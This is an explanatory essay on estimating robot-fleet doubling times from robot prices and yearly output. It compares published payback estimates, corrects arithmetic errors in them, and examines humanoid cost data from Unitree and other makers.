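# Estimating how fast a robot fleet could double from robot prices and output

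## What a robot doubling time measures

A robot doubling time is the time in which the number of working robots doubles. It is used in a debate about what would follow from full automation. At present people build robots, with some help from machines, and the supply of people limits how many they can build. If robots could do all of that work, from mining to assembly, every new robot would add to the workforce that builds robots, and the fleet would grow in proportion to its size. The simplest estimates of how long such a fleet would take to double are based on what a robot costs and what its work is worth in a year.

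The researcher Carl Shulman made the argument on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023 and discussed the speed of doubling again in *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI* (Wiblin and Harris, 2024). AGI is artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do the work people do. Later estimates of a robot's payback time (its cost divided by the net value it produces per year) range from six weeks to about five months. They come from *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025), *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) and *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026).

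### No single robot copies itself

Davidson and Hadshar expect self-replication to involve a set of factories full of different machines, which make parts for one another and can together produce more of the whole set. They think it unlikely that a single machine will build a copy of itself, as the phrase "self-replicating robot" suggests.

A humanoid contains 20 to 40 reducers, according to *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report from the research group Epoch AI (Denain and Rivière, 2026). A reducer is a gearbox that turns the fast, weak spin of a motor into the slow, strong movement of a joint, and manufacturers make them to tolerances of micrometres. A humanoid on an assembly line might fit a reducer into a knee, but to make the reducer it would need precision machine tools. Those tools need steel, electronics and motors of their own, which come from other factories with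 other machines.

For growth to go on for long, the whole set of computers, robots, factories and supporting equipment has to double. Shulman asked on the Dwarkesh Podcast how long that set takes to produce an equivalent quantity of itself. Davidson and Hadshar likewise count other physical actuators, meaning any machinery that moves things, along with the robots. For a while, the number of robots can grow faster than the whole set. Owners of car plants could switch them to making robots, and the number of humanoids might then double several times before anyone had to build a new plant. Counting only robots would make that look like self-replication, even though it was mostly existing plants changing what they make.

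### The fleet and yearly production

When writers say that robots are doubling, they may mean the fleet, which is the number of robots at work on a given day, or yearly production, which is the number made in a year. Davidson and Hadshar say the world's fleet last doubled over six years. Denain and Rivière estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025, with production doubling every 6 months, and about 570,000 robotic arms, with production doubling roughly every 8 years.

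A robot fleet can double even if annual production stays constant. The consultancy Deloitte puts sales of new industrial robots at roughly 500,000 a year, flat since 2021. If a fleet of two million gains 500,000 robots a year and loses none, it doubles in four years and takes another eight to double again. If production instead grows by a steady percentage for long enough, the fleet and annual production end up doubling at the same pace, and the difference between the two measures hardly matters. It matters most when a boom starts or stops.

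The six-month figure for humanoids is close to the longer payback times, but the two are unrelated, so neither supports the other. Denain and Rivière mostly set aside robots building robots, and they note that most of today's humanoids can do little useful work; buyers want them largely for research or marketing. People build these machines, with money that the machines did not earn. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (Zaccone, Tunstall and Ausubel, 2026) calls growth "Direct" when a new robot needs no contribution from existing robots, and "Replicative" when production rises with the number of robots already at work. It classes present-day humanoid manufacturing as Direct. The doubling times discussed here are about Replicative growth, which has not begun for humanoids.

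### The growth formula

Take a fleet of N robots. Each produces work worth v dollars a year, net of electricity, computing and repairs. The owners spend a share s of that value on new robots, and each new robot has a unit cost of c, so they add s·v·N/c robots a year. Meanwhile a fraction d of the fleet breaks, wears out or becomes obsolete each year, which removes d·N. Divide the net gain by N and the result is the yearly growth rate:

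g = s·v/c − d

N has dropped out, so a large fleet grows at the same rate as a small one, and the growth is exponential. After t years the fleet has multiplied by e^(g·t). It has doubled when g·t reaches the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69:

doubling time = ln 2 / g

Economists call this the growth equation of an "AK" economy, in which output is proportional to capital and owners save a fixed share of output. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) starts from such an economy to explain how output can grow without bound in finite time if capital becomes more productive as data accumulate. The robot formula holds v/c fixed, so it gives only exponential growth.

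With Davidson and Hadshar's figures, for example, a robot earns v = $240,000 a year and costs c = $100,000. It earns the price of 2.4 robots a year, so its payback time is 1/2.4 of a year, or 5 months.

The doubling time is shorter than the payback time, because new robots start earning before the old ones have earned back their price. Suppose the owners of 100 robots reinvest their earnings once a month. In the first month the fleet earns $2 million, which buys 20 more robots. The 120 robots then earn enough to buy 24, the 144 earn enough for about 29, and by the end of the fourth month the fleet has 207 robots. The original 100 take five months to earn back their price. If the owners reinvest continuously, doubling takes about 3.5 months.

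| Case | s | d (per year) | g (per year) | Payback time | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything reinvested, no losses | 1 | 0 | 2.40 | 5 months | 3.5 months |
| Everything reinvested, a third of the fleet lost each year | 1 | 1/3 | 2.07 | 5 months | 4.0 months |
| Half reinvested, a third of the fleet lost each year | 1/2 | 1/3 | 0.87 | 5 months | 9.6 months |

The loss rate of one third a year corresponds to a working life of three years around the clock, as Todd assumes in *How quickly could robots scale up?* As long as owners reinvest everything, these losses lengthen each doubling by only about two weeks, because the fleet adds 240 percent a year and loses 33 percent.

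A constant loss rate also somewhat overstates losses in a young fleet, because it applies equally to new and old robots. If every robot lasted exactly three years, a fast-growing fleet would contain very few machines near the end of their lives. Doubling would take about 3.5 months with everything reinvested and about 7 months with half reinvested, compared with 4 and 10 in the table. But Zaccone and colleagues suggest that early generations of robots may fail disproportionately often, which would lengthen these doubling times.

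The calculation can also count losses twice. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* deducts $25,000 a year from a robot's earnings for electricity, computing, maintenance and other depreciation. This works as long as d excludes any wear already deducted from v.

Reducing the reinvested share slows doubling more. Halving it halves the first term of the formula but leaves the losses unchanged, so the doubling time rises from 4 months to nearly 10. The fleet in the example would shrink if the share fell below about 14 percent. Zaccone and colleagues derive the same threshold in a more general form, in which the fleet shrinks when robot-made production per robot is lower than the retirement rate.

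In one illustrative case, they start from a billion humanoids in 2050 and assume that ordinary manufacturing continues and each robot lasts ten years. For humanoids to match humans in number by 2100, each existing robot would then need to contribute only about 0.13 new robots a year. The worked example's figure of 2.4 is about eighteen times as high.

The share s can also exceed 1. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that at returns of 200 percent a year, outside investors would put in so much money that the fleet would grow faster than its own earnings allow, until the market was saturated. If s is 2 and there are no losses, the formula gives a doubling time of under two months. At that speed, growth is probably limited by how fast factories can make robots, which the formula leaves out.

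### Payback time and doubling time

Published estimates usually use the payback time as the doubling time. Davidson and Hadshar do this in their first estimate, which they then adjust, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* does it on the condition that owners reinvest all the returns.

Within the formula, using the payback time as the doubling time is a tolerable shortcut because its errors run in opposite directions. Ignoring compounding makes the answer too long by almost half, while ignoring losses and consumption makes it too short. In the worked example, the errors cancel if owners reinvest about 83 percent of output and lose a third of the fleet each year, which makes the doubling time 5 months, the same as the payback time. As far as the published arguments show, nobody chose the shortcut for this reason, but it means the gap between 3.5 and 5 months is only a minor concern.

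The larger omission is the plant, parts and materials needed to build more robots, since a payback time measures only financial return. When Shulman gave his on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel pointed this out, and Shulman agreed that the physical return would differ. A robot that packs parcels earns its owner $240,000 a year without producing any robot parts. The owner can turn that money into 2.4 more robots only if manufacturers have the capacity and supplies to make them at the going price. Binder gives six weeks for a robot to pay for itself, but roughly a year for a fully automated economy to double its output. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* states that the payback time of each sector sets an upper limit on how fast the whole economy can grow. One slow but necessary sector can therefore hold growth down, however quickly robots earn back their price.

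### Conditions behind the formula

The formula assumes that v and c are constant and that a new robot starts work the day its owner pays for it. If three months pass between payment and a robot's first shift, the doubling time rises from 3.5 months to a little over 5.

The doubling time also assumes robots that can do every task in the chain. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that their scenario is artificial. They imagine that humanoids appear tomorrow that match humans at all physical work, cost what today's robots cost and have unlimited AI to direct them. People disagree about whether real robots will become this capable. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee discuss when AI systems could keep growing their own population with no people left. Cotra thinks this is nearly imminent, while Lee thinks it might never happen.

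But a fleet that still needs some human help could grow fast for a time. Binder estimates that if people must still do one task in twenty, production could grow twenty-fold before it ran short of workers, because those freed from the other nineteen tasks could move to the remaining one. The arithmetic seems right, but the estimate depends on displaced workers being able to learn the remaining task and living where the work is.

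The estimated doubling time assumes that parts remain available at today's prices. Denain and Rivière calculate that the world's current output of high-precision reducers would support about 500,000 humanoids a year if every suitable reducer went into one. A fleet of 100,000 robots growing at the rate in the first row of the table would initially add 240,000 robots a year, and that pace would reach 500,000 a year in less than four months. Suppliers would expand, and Denain and Rivière think reducer output could plausibly grow 10- to 30-fold by 2030 if demand surged. But that expansion would take years, while the estimated doubling time is a matter of months. In the meantime, buyers would bid up the price of reducers and c would rise.

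Finally, factory space must be available to rent. The $100,000 price of a robot includes a small charge for the use of a plant that someone built earlier and expects to use for many years. A buyer of a few thousand robots can rely on existing plants, but a fleet that keeps doubling eventually needs new ones. Davidson and Hadshar find that the cost and building time of new plants lengthen their estimated doubling time from 5 months to between one and two years, before they allow for any savings on human labour.

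## The simple payback calculation in published estimates

The published payback calculations all use human pay to value a robot's work. Their authors start from what a worker earns, raise it because a robot can work through the night and perhaps faster than most people, and compare the result with the price of the robot:

payback time = price of a robot / (hourly pay × hours worked per year × productivity relative to the worker)

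The denominator of this fraction is the annual output value, which is what it would cost to have human workers do a year of the robot's work.

### Shulman's two interviews

Shulman began with computer chips before turning to robots. He told Patel in 2023 that a GPU, the kind of chip that runs most AI systems, costs tens of thousands of dollars and would earn that back in a few weeks if it could do work for which skilled people charge $100 an hour. In the 2024 interview from Wiblin and Harris, he gave a more exact example, in which a $30,000 chip earns back its price in 300 hours at $100 an hour, or twelve and a half days of continuous work.

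A factory robot takes longer to pay for itself. In Shulman's example for Patel, a human factory worker earns $50,000 a year. An outstanding worker who earned more and never stopped working might produce "a few hundred thousand dollars" of value in a year. A $50,000 robot that replaced this worker would earn back its price in "some months".

He did not break down the output figure, but it is easy to reconstruct. A week has 168 hours, a little over four times a 40-hour work week, so an ordinary $50,000 worker who never stopped would earn about $210,000 a year. At that rate, the robot would pay for itself in just under three months. If the outstanding worker earns 50% more per hour, the annual figure rises to $315,000 and the payback time falls to just under two months.

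The 2024 version has a wider price range and no wage. Shulman told Wiblin and Harris that industrial robots costing $50,000 to $100,000 could each replace several workers if they had good enough software, and that this suggests a payback time "well under a year". If "several" means three, and each worker earns the $50,000 of the earlier interview, the robot produces $150,000 a year and pays for itself in four months at the lower price or eight at the higher. If it replaced only two workers, the $100,000 robot would need a full year. Shulman was assuming much better robots and an industry many times its present size, so his figure is a forecast about future machines, and today's price is only a rough guide to what they would cost.

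The phrase "several workers" can also lead a reader to count the same hours twice. A robot that works at an ordinary human pace for all 168 hours of the week does the work of about four people on 40-hour weeks, so the phrase probably already includes night work. Multiplying by another three or four for night work would then overstate the robot's output by that factor.

### Five months and six weeks

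Davidson and Hadshar start with $40,000 a year, the pay of a US manual labourer. They multiply it by 3 because robots can work day and night, and by 2 because robots directed by AI would match the most productive human workers. That makes $240,000 a year. They put the cost of making a humanoid between $30,000 and $150,000 and settle on $100,000, the figure Todd also uses for today's humanoids. At that price, the robot pays for itself in 5 months.

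Binder assumes a $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of a worker who costs $30 an hour. The robot would earn back its price in 1,000 hours, or just under six weeks. Over a full year of 8,760 hours, it would produce $262,800 worth of work.

The six-week estimate holds only if the robot works every hour of the week, doing the work of more than four full-time employees. The essay describes this robot as a substitute for "a single human worker", which a reader could take to mean one ordinary job of about 2,000 hours a year. At that rate, the same 1,000 hours would take six months.

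| Estimate | Price of a robot | Annual output value | Payback time, recalculated | Payback time, as stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shulman to Patel, 2023 | $50,000 | $210,000 to $315,000 | 1.9 to 2.9 months | some months |
| Shulman to Wiblin and Harris, 2024 | $50,000 to $100,000 | $150,000 | 4 to 8 months | well under a year |
| Davidson and Hadshar, 2025 | $100,000 | $240,000 | 5 months | about 5 months |
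| Binder, 2026 | $30,000 | $262,800 | 1.4 months | six weeks |

The output values for Shulman's two interviews depend on the reconstructions above. The other two follow directly from the authors' own inputs.

None of these calculations deducts running costs, as a payback time strictly should, but this makes little difference. If each robot cost $25,000 a year to run, the amount deducted in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a payback time of 5 months would become 5.6 months, and one of six weeks would become about six and a half.

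### Why the two results differ

Five months is about 3.65 times as long as Binder's six weeks. The robot prices differ by a factor of 3.33 and the annual output values by a factor of only 1.10, which multiply to about 3.65.

Davidson and Hadshar's payback time is 21.7 weeks, 15.8 weeks longer than the other estimate. Changing only the robot price, from $100,000 to $30,000, shortens it by 15.2 weeks, to 6.5. Changing only the output value, to the higher figure, shortens it to 19.8 weeks. Price therefore accounts for 88 to 96 percent of the gap, depending on which input one changes first.

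The estimates differ mostly because their prices refer to different situations. Davidson and Hadshar use today's robot prices, while Binder assumes that factories produce robots in the same numbers as cars. At $30,000, the low end of Davidson and Hadshar's price range, their method gives almost exactly Binder's answer. At $150,000, the high end, it gives seven and a half months.

It would be a mistake, though, to treat the near-agreement on output value as two estimates confirming each other. The totals are close because differences in the inputs happen to cancel:

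| Input | Davidson and Hadshar | Binder |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay | $20 | $30 |
| Hours worked per year | 6,000 | 8,760 |
| Productivity relative to the worker | 2 | 1 |
| Annual output value | $240,000 | $262,800 |

The $20 an hour is a $40,000 salary divided by a 2,000-hour working year, and the 6,000 hours are three times that working year. Binder assumes higher pay and longer hours, but makes no allowance for a robot doing the job better than the person it replaces.

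That last difference is an assumption about ability. Binder's robot is human-equal, meaning it does manual work as well and as fast as a competent worker, while Davidson and Hadshar's is twice as productive. If theirs were human-equal, its output value would fall to $120,000 and its payback time would double to 10 months, more than seven times Binder's figure. Price would then explain only about 60 percent of the gap (measured in logarithms, so the order of the changes does not matter), and pay and working hours would explain the rest.

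Mixing inputs from the two published estimates also gives a better idea of the calculation's uncertainty than the published answers do. With the lower pay, shorter hours, human-equal ability and a $100,000 robot, the result is 10 months. With the higher pay, longer hours, doubled productivity and a $30,000 robot, it is three weeks.

A cheaper robot can also work much more slowly and still pay for itself within a year. With Davidson and Hadshar's pay and hours, the $100,000 robot would have to work at 83 percent of an ordinary labourer's pace to produce $100,000 worth of work in that time. The $30,000 robot, working every hour of the year at Binder's rate of pay, would need only 11 percent of a worker's pace. These percentages assume that an employer would pay for slow work in proportion to its speed, which is doubtful on an assembly line, where one slow machine can hold up all the others.

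### Checking a payback calculation

Davidson and Hadshar's summary table inverts the payback calculation. It defines the doubling time as the wage of a productive worker divided by the cost of making a humanoid. With their figures, that is $240,000 a year divided by $100,000, or 2.4 per year, which is a rate. The result would also fall if robots became more expensive, whereas a payback time should rise. A reader who took the result for 2.4 years would overstate the payback time nearly sixfold. In the text below the table, Davidson and Hadshar correctly divide the cost by the wage and get 5 months.

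The same table also has the ratio for factories upside down, dividing the value a factory adds in a year by the value of its buildings and equipment. The text again has it right, with an example in which a $1 billion factory that produces $0.5 billion of value a year takes two years to produce its own worth. The table's formula would give half a year. The text's other example, a $1 billion factory that produces $1 billion a year, doesn't reveal the mistake because the two numbers are equal, so the ratio is one either way.

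Davidson and Hadshar give the yearly output of all US manufacturing as $2.6 billion and its physical capital as $5.4 billion. They must mean trillions, since half a dozen factories like the one in their example would be worth more than $5.4 billion. Both numbers are wrong by the same factor, so dividing capital by output still gives the right answer, about two years.

One arithmetic error comes closer to changing a conclusion. The paper argues that a doubling time of two years is long enough for robots to pay for new factories. Its reasoning is that a robot produces six times as much value in two years as in 5 months, while the factory costs included in its price rise fivefold. But two years is only 4.8 times as long as 5 months. If factory costs made up the whole price, a $100,000 robot would now cost $500,000 and earn $480,000 in two years. The conclusion still holds because the price also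 covers materials and labour, which do not rise fivefold. The robot earns back its cost as long as factory costs are no more than 95 percent of the original price.

The price and the output may not belong to the same machine. Shulman's $50,000 is his figure for what some of the nicer industrial robots cost now, while the output is that of an excellent human worker. He also told Patel that hands are one of the expensive parts of a robot and that manufacturers make them only in small numbers. A robot that could replace that worker might therefore cost more than $50,000 at first, though Shulman expects better software to create demand for much larger production runs.

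A robot's price can also leave out the AI that controls it. Binder treats this AI separately from the robot's body and expects it to be cheap. If every $30,000 robot needed its own $30,000 chip, the estimate would rise from six weeks to twelve. Sharing chips between robots or using cheaper ones would bring it back down.

### About one year, or a few years?

Davidson and Hadshar also state their final answer in two ways. In the main text of their note, they write that robots might at first double in number "on the order of a year", but they end the first appendix with "on the order of a few years, rather than months or decades". People may quote either, so it matters which one their calculation supports.

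That appendix contains two calculations. The first is the payback calculation, which gives one to two years after allowing for new factories. If half the cost of making a robot is human mental work that AI would do almost for free, this falls to between six months and a year. The second starts from the two years that US manufacturing needs to produce its own worth of physical capital. Dividing this by 2 to 4, assuming AI would run the factories better, also gives between six months and a year.

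The paper gives two reasons why doublings in the real world might be faster than the payback calculation implies: people would help to make the first robots, and manufacturers could convert existing plants. As a historical comparison, it mentions that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have doubled about every two years, though people made all of those goods. The second appendix uses a doubling time of about one year as the starting value for another calculation.

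The calculation therefore supports "about one year", and "a few years" looks like a slip in the wording. Even without any of the savings from AI, the result would be roughly two years at most. The note calls itself rough and expresses less confidence than usual in its methods and conclusions, so a real doubling time of a few years would not be very surprising, but the note does not contain reasons to expect one.

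### A starting point for the authors too

All of these authors correct the payback time before they state a doubling time. Shulman told Patel that he was using it "as a start". He then allowed for a tenfold rise in factory costs, weighed this against large savings from AI and mass production, and arrived at a doubling time of less than a year. In the interview from Wiblin and Harris, he pointed out that chips would cost more if their makers expanded very quickly, because the makers would have to recover their equipment costs sooner, and that much the same applies to robots.

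Davidson and Hadshar call their 5-month calculation too simplistic, and even after correcting it, they give it less weight than the one based on factories. Binder uses the six-week payback time to show that robot labour would be cheap, but estimates growth from government statistics on what industries buy from one another. The two payback times differ by a factor of almost four, but after these corrections both estimates put the doubling time at roughly a year.

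## Choosing the price of a robot

Binder's $30,000 and Davidson and Hadshar's $100,000 can both be fair prices for a humanoid, depending on the robot and what the price covers. The lowest figure is usually the cost of the parts. Adding assembly and factory overhead gives the unit cost, or the cost of making one more robot. The selling price also covers design, marketing and profit, and the buyer then pays to install the robot and set it up for a job.

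A robot's unit cost plus installation gives a better estimate of how fast a fleet could double than its selling price plus installation does. The selling price includes the maker's profit, which uses up no steel, machine time or labour and can be spent on more robots. A buyer who wants to know how soon a robot will pay for itself still needs the selling price plus installation.

### What the selling price contains

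Unitree (宇树科技), a Chinese company that shipped more humanoids than any other in 2025, published its costs in its stock-market prospectus, *招股说明书* (2026). It sold 5,215 humanoids in 2025 at an average of 166,400 yuan, or about $23,800 at 7 yuan to the dollar. Each one cost about 61,300 yuan ($8,800) to make, so the selling price was 2.7 times the unit cost.

The table divides up that $23,800. It is approximate, because it applies averages for everything Unitree sells, including robot dogs, to the humanoids alone.

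| Part of the price | Dollars per humanoid | If robots and AI did the work |
|---|---|---|
| Parts and materials | 7,200 | Remains, but suppliers' wages and profits would shrink |
| Assembly wages | 700 | Robot time replaces wages |
| Factory overhead, including rent | 900 | Mostly remains |
| Research and design | 2,000 | AI does most of it, and more robots share the cost |
| Selling and advertising | 2,000 | Mostly vanishes if the makers use the robots themselves |
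| Administration | 700 | AI does most of it |
| Profit, tax and staff share awards | 10,300 | Uses almost no physical resources |

Assembly wages are only 3 percent of the price, but automation could save more than that because most of the wages in a robot are included in the price of its parts. Unitree builds its own motors and joints, but it buys most of its mechanical parts custom-made and pays other firms to assemble circuit boards and mould plastic. Raw metal and plastic made up less than 1 percent of the materials it bought in 2025. Workers at other firms had already processed nearly everything else.

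The price of parts also covers most of the factory capital, because the suppliers own the expensive machine tools and recover their cost through that price. Unitree made nearly 32,000 robots in 2025, most of them dogs, but it owns no buildings, and its machinery originally cost 13.1 million yuan ($1.9 million). Dividing that cost by the number of robots would leave out the suppliers' machine tools and suggest that a robot factory costs almost nothing.

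### Humanoid prices in 2026

*More people will own a humanoid robot than a car by 2060* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports Bank of America's estimate of what humanoids cost to make. *宇树要上市了，它是怎么赚到钱的* (差评, 2026) gives the current list price of Unitree's G1. *宇树的610亿发行市值，多少属于机器人，多少属于人形故事* (陈, 2026) reports orders of more than $300 million for about 1,000 Digit robots, humanoids from the American company Agility Robotics.

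| Robot | Amount | What the amount is | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unitree G1, basic version (132 cm, 35 kg) | $12,100 | List price, 2026 | 差评 |
| Tesla Optimus (full-size) | $20,000 | Reported target | Binder |
| All Unitree humanoids, mainly the G1 | $23,800 | Average selling price, 2025 | 宇树科技 |
| Chinese-made humanoid | $35,000 | Parts, 2025 | Lichtenberg |
| Unitree H1 (180 cm, 47 kg) | $84,800 | Average price of the first five, 2023 | 宇树科技 |
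| Western humanoids at the pilot stage | $90,000 to $100,000 | Production cost | Lichtenberg |
| UBTech humanoids (full-size) | $109,000 | Humanoid revenue per robot sold, 2025 | 宇树科技 |
| Agility's next Digit | about $300,000 | Order value per robot | 陈 |

The UBTech figure is the company's humanoid revenue divided by the 1,079 full-size humanoids it sold, but that revenue may include software or smaller models. The Digit orders run over several years, so they may include service as well as the machine.

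A G1 would pay for itself in under three weeks and a Digit in 15 months if each produced the $240,000 a year that Davidson and Hadshar expect from a humanoid. But a G1 cannot do that much work, so its payback time is meaningless. It is the height of a child, and buyers of the basic version cannot program it, only give it standard commands to walk, run, dance or interact. Unitree lists hands as separate components: a three-fingered hand that holds about 500 grams, a five-fingered hand that holds up to 4.5 kilograms, and a simple gripper that holds up to 20 kilograms.

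Factories do not yet use Unitree's robots on a large scale, according to 财新网's *宇树发布上市后首份财报 营收增速放缓、利润下降* (2026). The price of a G1 is good evidence that a company can build a small walking robot cheaply. It is much weaker evidence of the price of a human-equal robot, which would need strong arms and capable hands and would have to survive years of continuous work.

The amounts for larger robots are closer than they look. If parts make up about 82 percent of unit cost, as at Unitree, and the maker earns Unitree's 2025 profit margin on humanoids, a robot with $35,000 of parts would have a unit cost of about $43,000 and sell for about $116,000. That price is close to what UBTech receives. UBTech's margin across all its products was lower, at 38 percent. Applying that margin to its humanoids would put their unit cost at about $68,000.

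The $100,000 in Davidson and Hadshar's calculation looks about right as the selling price of a full-size humanoid made in China, but high as its unit cost. A unit cost of $43,000 to $68,000 would give a payback time of two to three and a half months, not counting installation, if such a robot could do the work. For Western robots still at the pilot stage, $100,000 is close to the unit cost.

### Targets and subsidised prices

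Tesla's $20,000 figure is a target. Optimus is not on sale, and Tesla uses it mainly for development and testing, as 陈 notes. The target presumably depends on large production runs, as Binder's $30,000 does.

An estimate that uses the target as today's cost can count the same savings twice. It might start from $20,000 and then make robots cheaper still as production grows, even though the $20,000 already assumes much of that growth. Todd's $10,000 robot carries the same risk, because he starts at $100,000 and assumes a thousandfold increase in production to reach that figure.

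A real selling price can also understate a robot's cost if someone other than the buyer covers part of it. Government support explains little of Unitree's low prices. In 2025 the company received 17.7 million yuan in grants and saved 104 million through tax breaks, together about 7 percent of its revenue. Even without this support, its average humanoid would have sold for far more than its unit cost. Suppliers may also receive support that would not appear in Unitree's accounts.

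UBTech's prices depend more on its investors. 甲子光年's *同样卖超10亿元，优必选和宇树的财务曲线为何反着来？* (2026), a comparison of the two companies, reports that UBTech lost 279 million yuan from operations in the first half of 2026 on revenue of 1.27 billion. Its products sold for well above their production cost, with a gross margin of 44.7 percent, but the difference did not cover design, selling and administration. To break even on the same sales volume, it would have had to charge about 22 percent more.

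Rental fees are even harder to interpret. According to Lichtenberg, the Norwegian start-up 1X rents out a household humanoid for $499 a month, or about $18,000 over three years. The company could be making a profit on a robot that is cheap to build, or taking a loss on an expensive one to win customers early.

### A robot arm and a working cell

To do useful work such as welding or packing, an industrial arm needs a tool at its end, fixtures to hold the work in place, safety barriers and a program for its movements. Engineers call the complete arrangement a cell.

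Thunder Said Energy's *Industrial robot costs*, a data file from an energy consultancy, covers more than 20 installations. The average robot cost $130,000 to deploy, replaced 1.3 full-time jobs and paid for itself in a year and a half. Those figures imply that each robot saved about $87,000 a year, or $67,000 per job replaced. Companies probably publicise their successes more than their failures, so an ordinary installation may do worse.

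If the arm alone cost $50,000, as in Shulman's example, the rest of the installation would cost $80,000. Leaving out that $80,000 would shorten the payback time from 18 months to 7, but only by ignoring equipment and work the robot needs to produce the same savings.

Better AI could remove some of these extra costs. Binder points out that industrial arms could neither see nor think, so engineers had to program every motion in advance, at massive cost. A robot that understood instructions and could find a part by sight would need much less programming and perhaps fewer fixtures, though it would still need tools such as a welding gun. Humanoids could save more because they can in principle use people's existing tools and workstations, but the cost of preparing them for a job would have to fall along with their price.

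### How fast prices have fallen

In 2015 the Boston Consulting Group published costs for a robotic spot welder, which joins sheet metal in car plants. The Los Angeles Times' *Robots replacing human factory workers at faster pace* describes them as the cost of owning and operating the robot. It was $182,000 in 2005 and $133,000 in 2014, and was forecast to be $103,000 in 2025. The cost therefore fell by 3.4 percent a year between 2005 and 2014, and the consultants expected it to fall by 2.3 percent a year from then until 2025.

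It is hard to tell whether the forecast came true. Thunder Said Energy's average of $130,000, from December 2025, includes only the cost of deployment and covers jobs as different as painting cars and tying ribbons around chocolate boxes. It doesn't suggest a dramatic fall in price, but it also doesn't show what a spot welder costs. Boston Consulting also expected investment in industrial robots to grow by 10 percent a year through 2025, but Deloitte's figures show that the number sold each year has been flat since 2021.

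Humanoid prices have fallen much faster. The bank Goldman Sachs reported in 2024 that the cost of making one had dropped by 40 percent in a year. Unitree's accounts cover what happened around and after that, and they allow a comparison between prices and costs:

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids sold | 5 | 412 | 5,215 |
| Average price of a humanoid | $84,800 | $37,200 | $23,800 |
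| Unit cost of a humanoid | $10,500 | $11,400 | $8,800 |
| Average price of a robot dog | $5,500 | $4,600 | $4,300 |
| Unit cost of a robot dog | $3,100 | $2,200 | $1,900 |

Over the two years, the average price of a humanoid fell by 72 percent while the unit cost fell by only 16 percent, so most of the price drop came out of Unitree's profit margin. The first five robots were rare enough to sell for eight times what they cost to make, and 宇树科技 warns against comparing them with later sales. By 2025 there were many more competitors, and Unitree cut its prices.

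The change from 2024 to 2025 is a better guide, with price down 36 percent and unit cost down 23 percent, though it does not follow a single model. Unitree was selling more of the G1, which is smaller than the H1 and cheaper to make. Its managers also credit cheaper production and purchasing (郑, 2026, *宇树科技 IPO路演 募资近半投向“大脑”研发*). Humanoid sales rose nearly thirteenfold that year, and costs tend to fall as cumulative production grows (the experience curve), so the same fall might take much longer in an industry that grew more slowly.

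The unit cost of the robot dogs fell by 39 percent over the two years, while their price fell by 21 percent. Someone who used selling prices to track costs would therefore have overestimated the fall in cost for humanoids and underestimated it for dogs.

Prices have kept falling in 2026. Unitree has cut the price of the basic G1 by 14 percent, from 99,000 yuan to 85,000, and *增收不增利，宇树科技第三季度净利润环比下降49.55%* (胡, 2026) reports price falls for some humanoid models across the industry. Unitree's gross margin shrank from 58.4 to 50.6 percent over the first three quarters, according to Z Finance's *宇树上市首份季报* (2026). A 16 percent price cut with no change in costs would reduce the margin by the same amount. A shift towards less profitable products could also explain the decline, but the margin gives little reason to think that costs fell as fast as prices this year.

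Bank of America expects the parts of a Chinese-made humanoid to cost less than $17,000 by 2030, down from $35,000 in 2025, a fall of about 13 percent a year. Together with Unitree's 23 percent, this gives some support to an estimate that assumes a fall of 13 to 23 percent a year. Extending Goldman Sachs's 40 percent for several more years would be much more speculative.

### Running costs and working life

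Todd calculates that the hardware for a $10,000 robot costs about $0.40 an hour if the robot runs day and night for three years, or 26,280 hours. He guesses that maintenance would take another third of the purchase price each year, since robots are more complex than cars, and this roughly doubles the hourly cost. Tesla's Optimus draws about 0.3 kilowatts, which costs $0.03 an hour at US electricity prices.

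Computing was by far the largest cost when Todd wrote in January 2025. He reasoned that a person can take in or produce about 300 tokens of text a minute (a token is a short piece of a word). He allowed ten times as many for video and for checking the results, which gives 180,000 tokens an hour. At the price of o1, then OpenAI's most expensive model, that came to about $10 an hour.

Todd also expected AI to become about three times as efficient each year, which would cut the $10 to about $1.10 after two years. No one has quoted this as the price of controlling a real robot, but a dedicated $30,000 chip running continuously for three years would cost about the same per hour. The number of tokens is the weaker assumption. If a robot needed ten times as many tokens to do skilled work with its hands, computing would cost $11 an hour.

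| Cost per hour | $10,000 robot | $100,000 robot |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware, over three years | $0.38 | $3.81 |
| Maintenance | $0.38 | $3.81 |
| Electricity | $0.03 | $0.03 |
| Computing, after two years of Todd's price falls | $1.11 | $1.11 |
| Total | $1.90 | $8.76 |

Computing is still more than half the total for the cheap robot but a small part of it for the expensive one, whose maintenance costs more than three times as much as its computing. These costs would lengthen Davidson and Hadshar's payback time from 5 months to 6, if the $100,000 robot works the 6,000 hours a year that they assume. At the computing price of January 2025, the payback time would have been just over 8 months.

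Developing the AI also costs money. Unitree spent 19 percent of its revenue on research in the third quarter of 2026, and Z Finance reports that much of the increase went into AI models and computing. A company pays for this development once, however many robots use it, so the cost per robot would be small in a large fleet but considerable in a small one.

The three-year working life is a guess. Unitree released its first humanoid in August 2023, so hardly any humanoid can have worked continuously for that long. A robot working around the clock for three years would also work as many hours as a full-time employee does in about 13 years. If a $100,000 robot wore out after a single year of 6,000 hours, its hardware would cost about $17 an hour. Davidson and Hadshar value the robot's work at $40 an hour, so it would still earn back its price, but replacing worn-out robots would take more than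 40 percent of the fleet's output.

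## Valuing a year of robot work

The other half of a payback calculation is the annual output value. Davidson and Hadshar's $240,000 and Binder's $262,800 both describe a robot that needs no human help, makes no costly mistakes and always has work to do. For a robot that falls short of this, the calculation needs more factors:

annual output value = hourly wage × hours worked × (relative speed × success share − supervision)

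Relative speed is the number of attempts the robot makes in an hour, divided by the number a competent person makes. The success share is the fraction of the robot's attempts that succeed. Supervision is the number of hours of human help the robot needs for each hour it works. The formula assumes that helpers earn the same wage as the worker the robot replaces.

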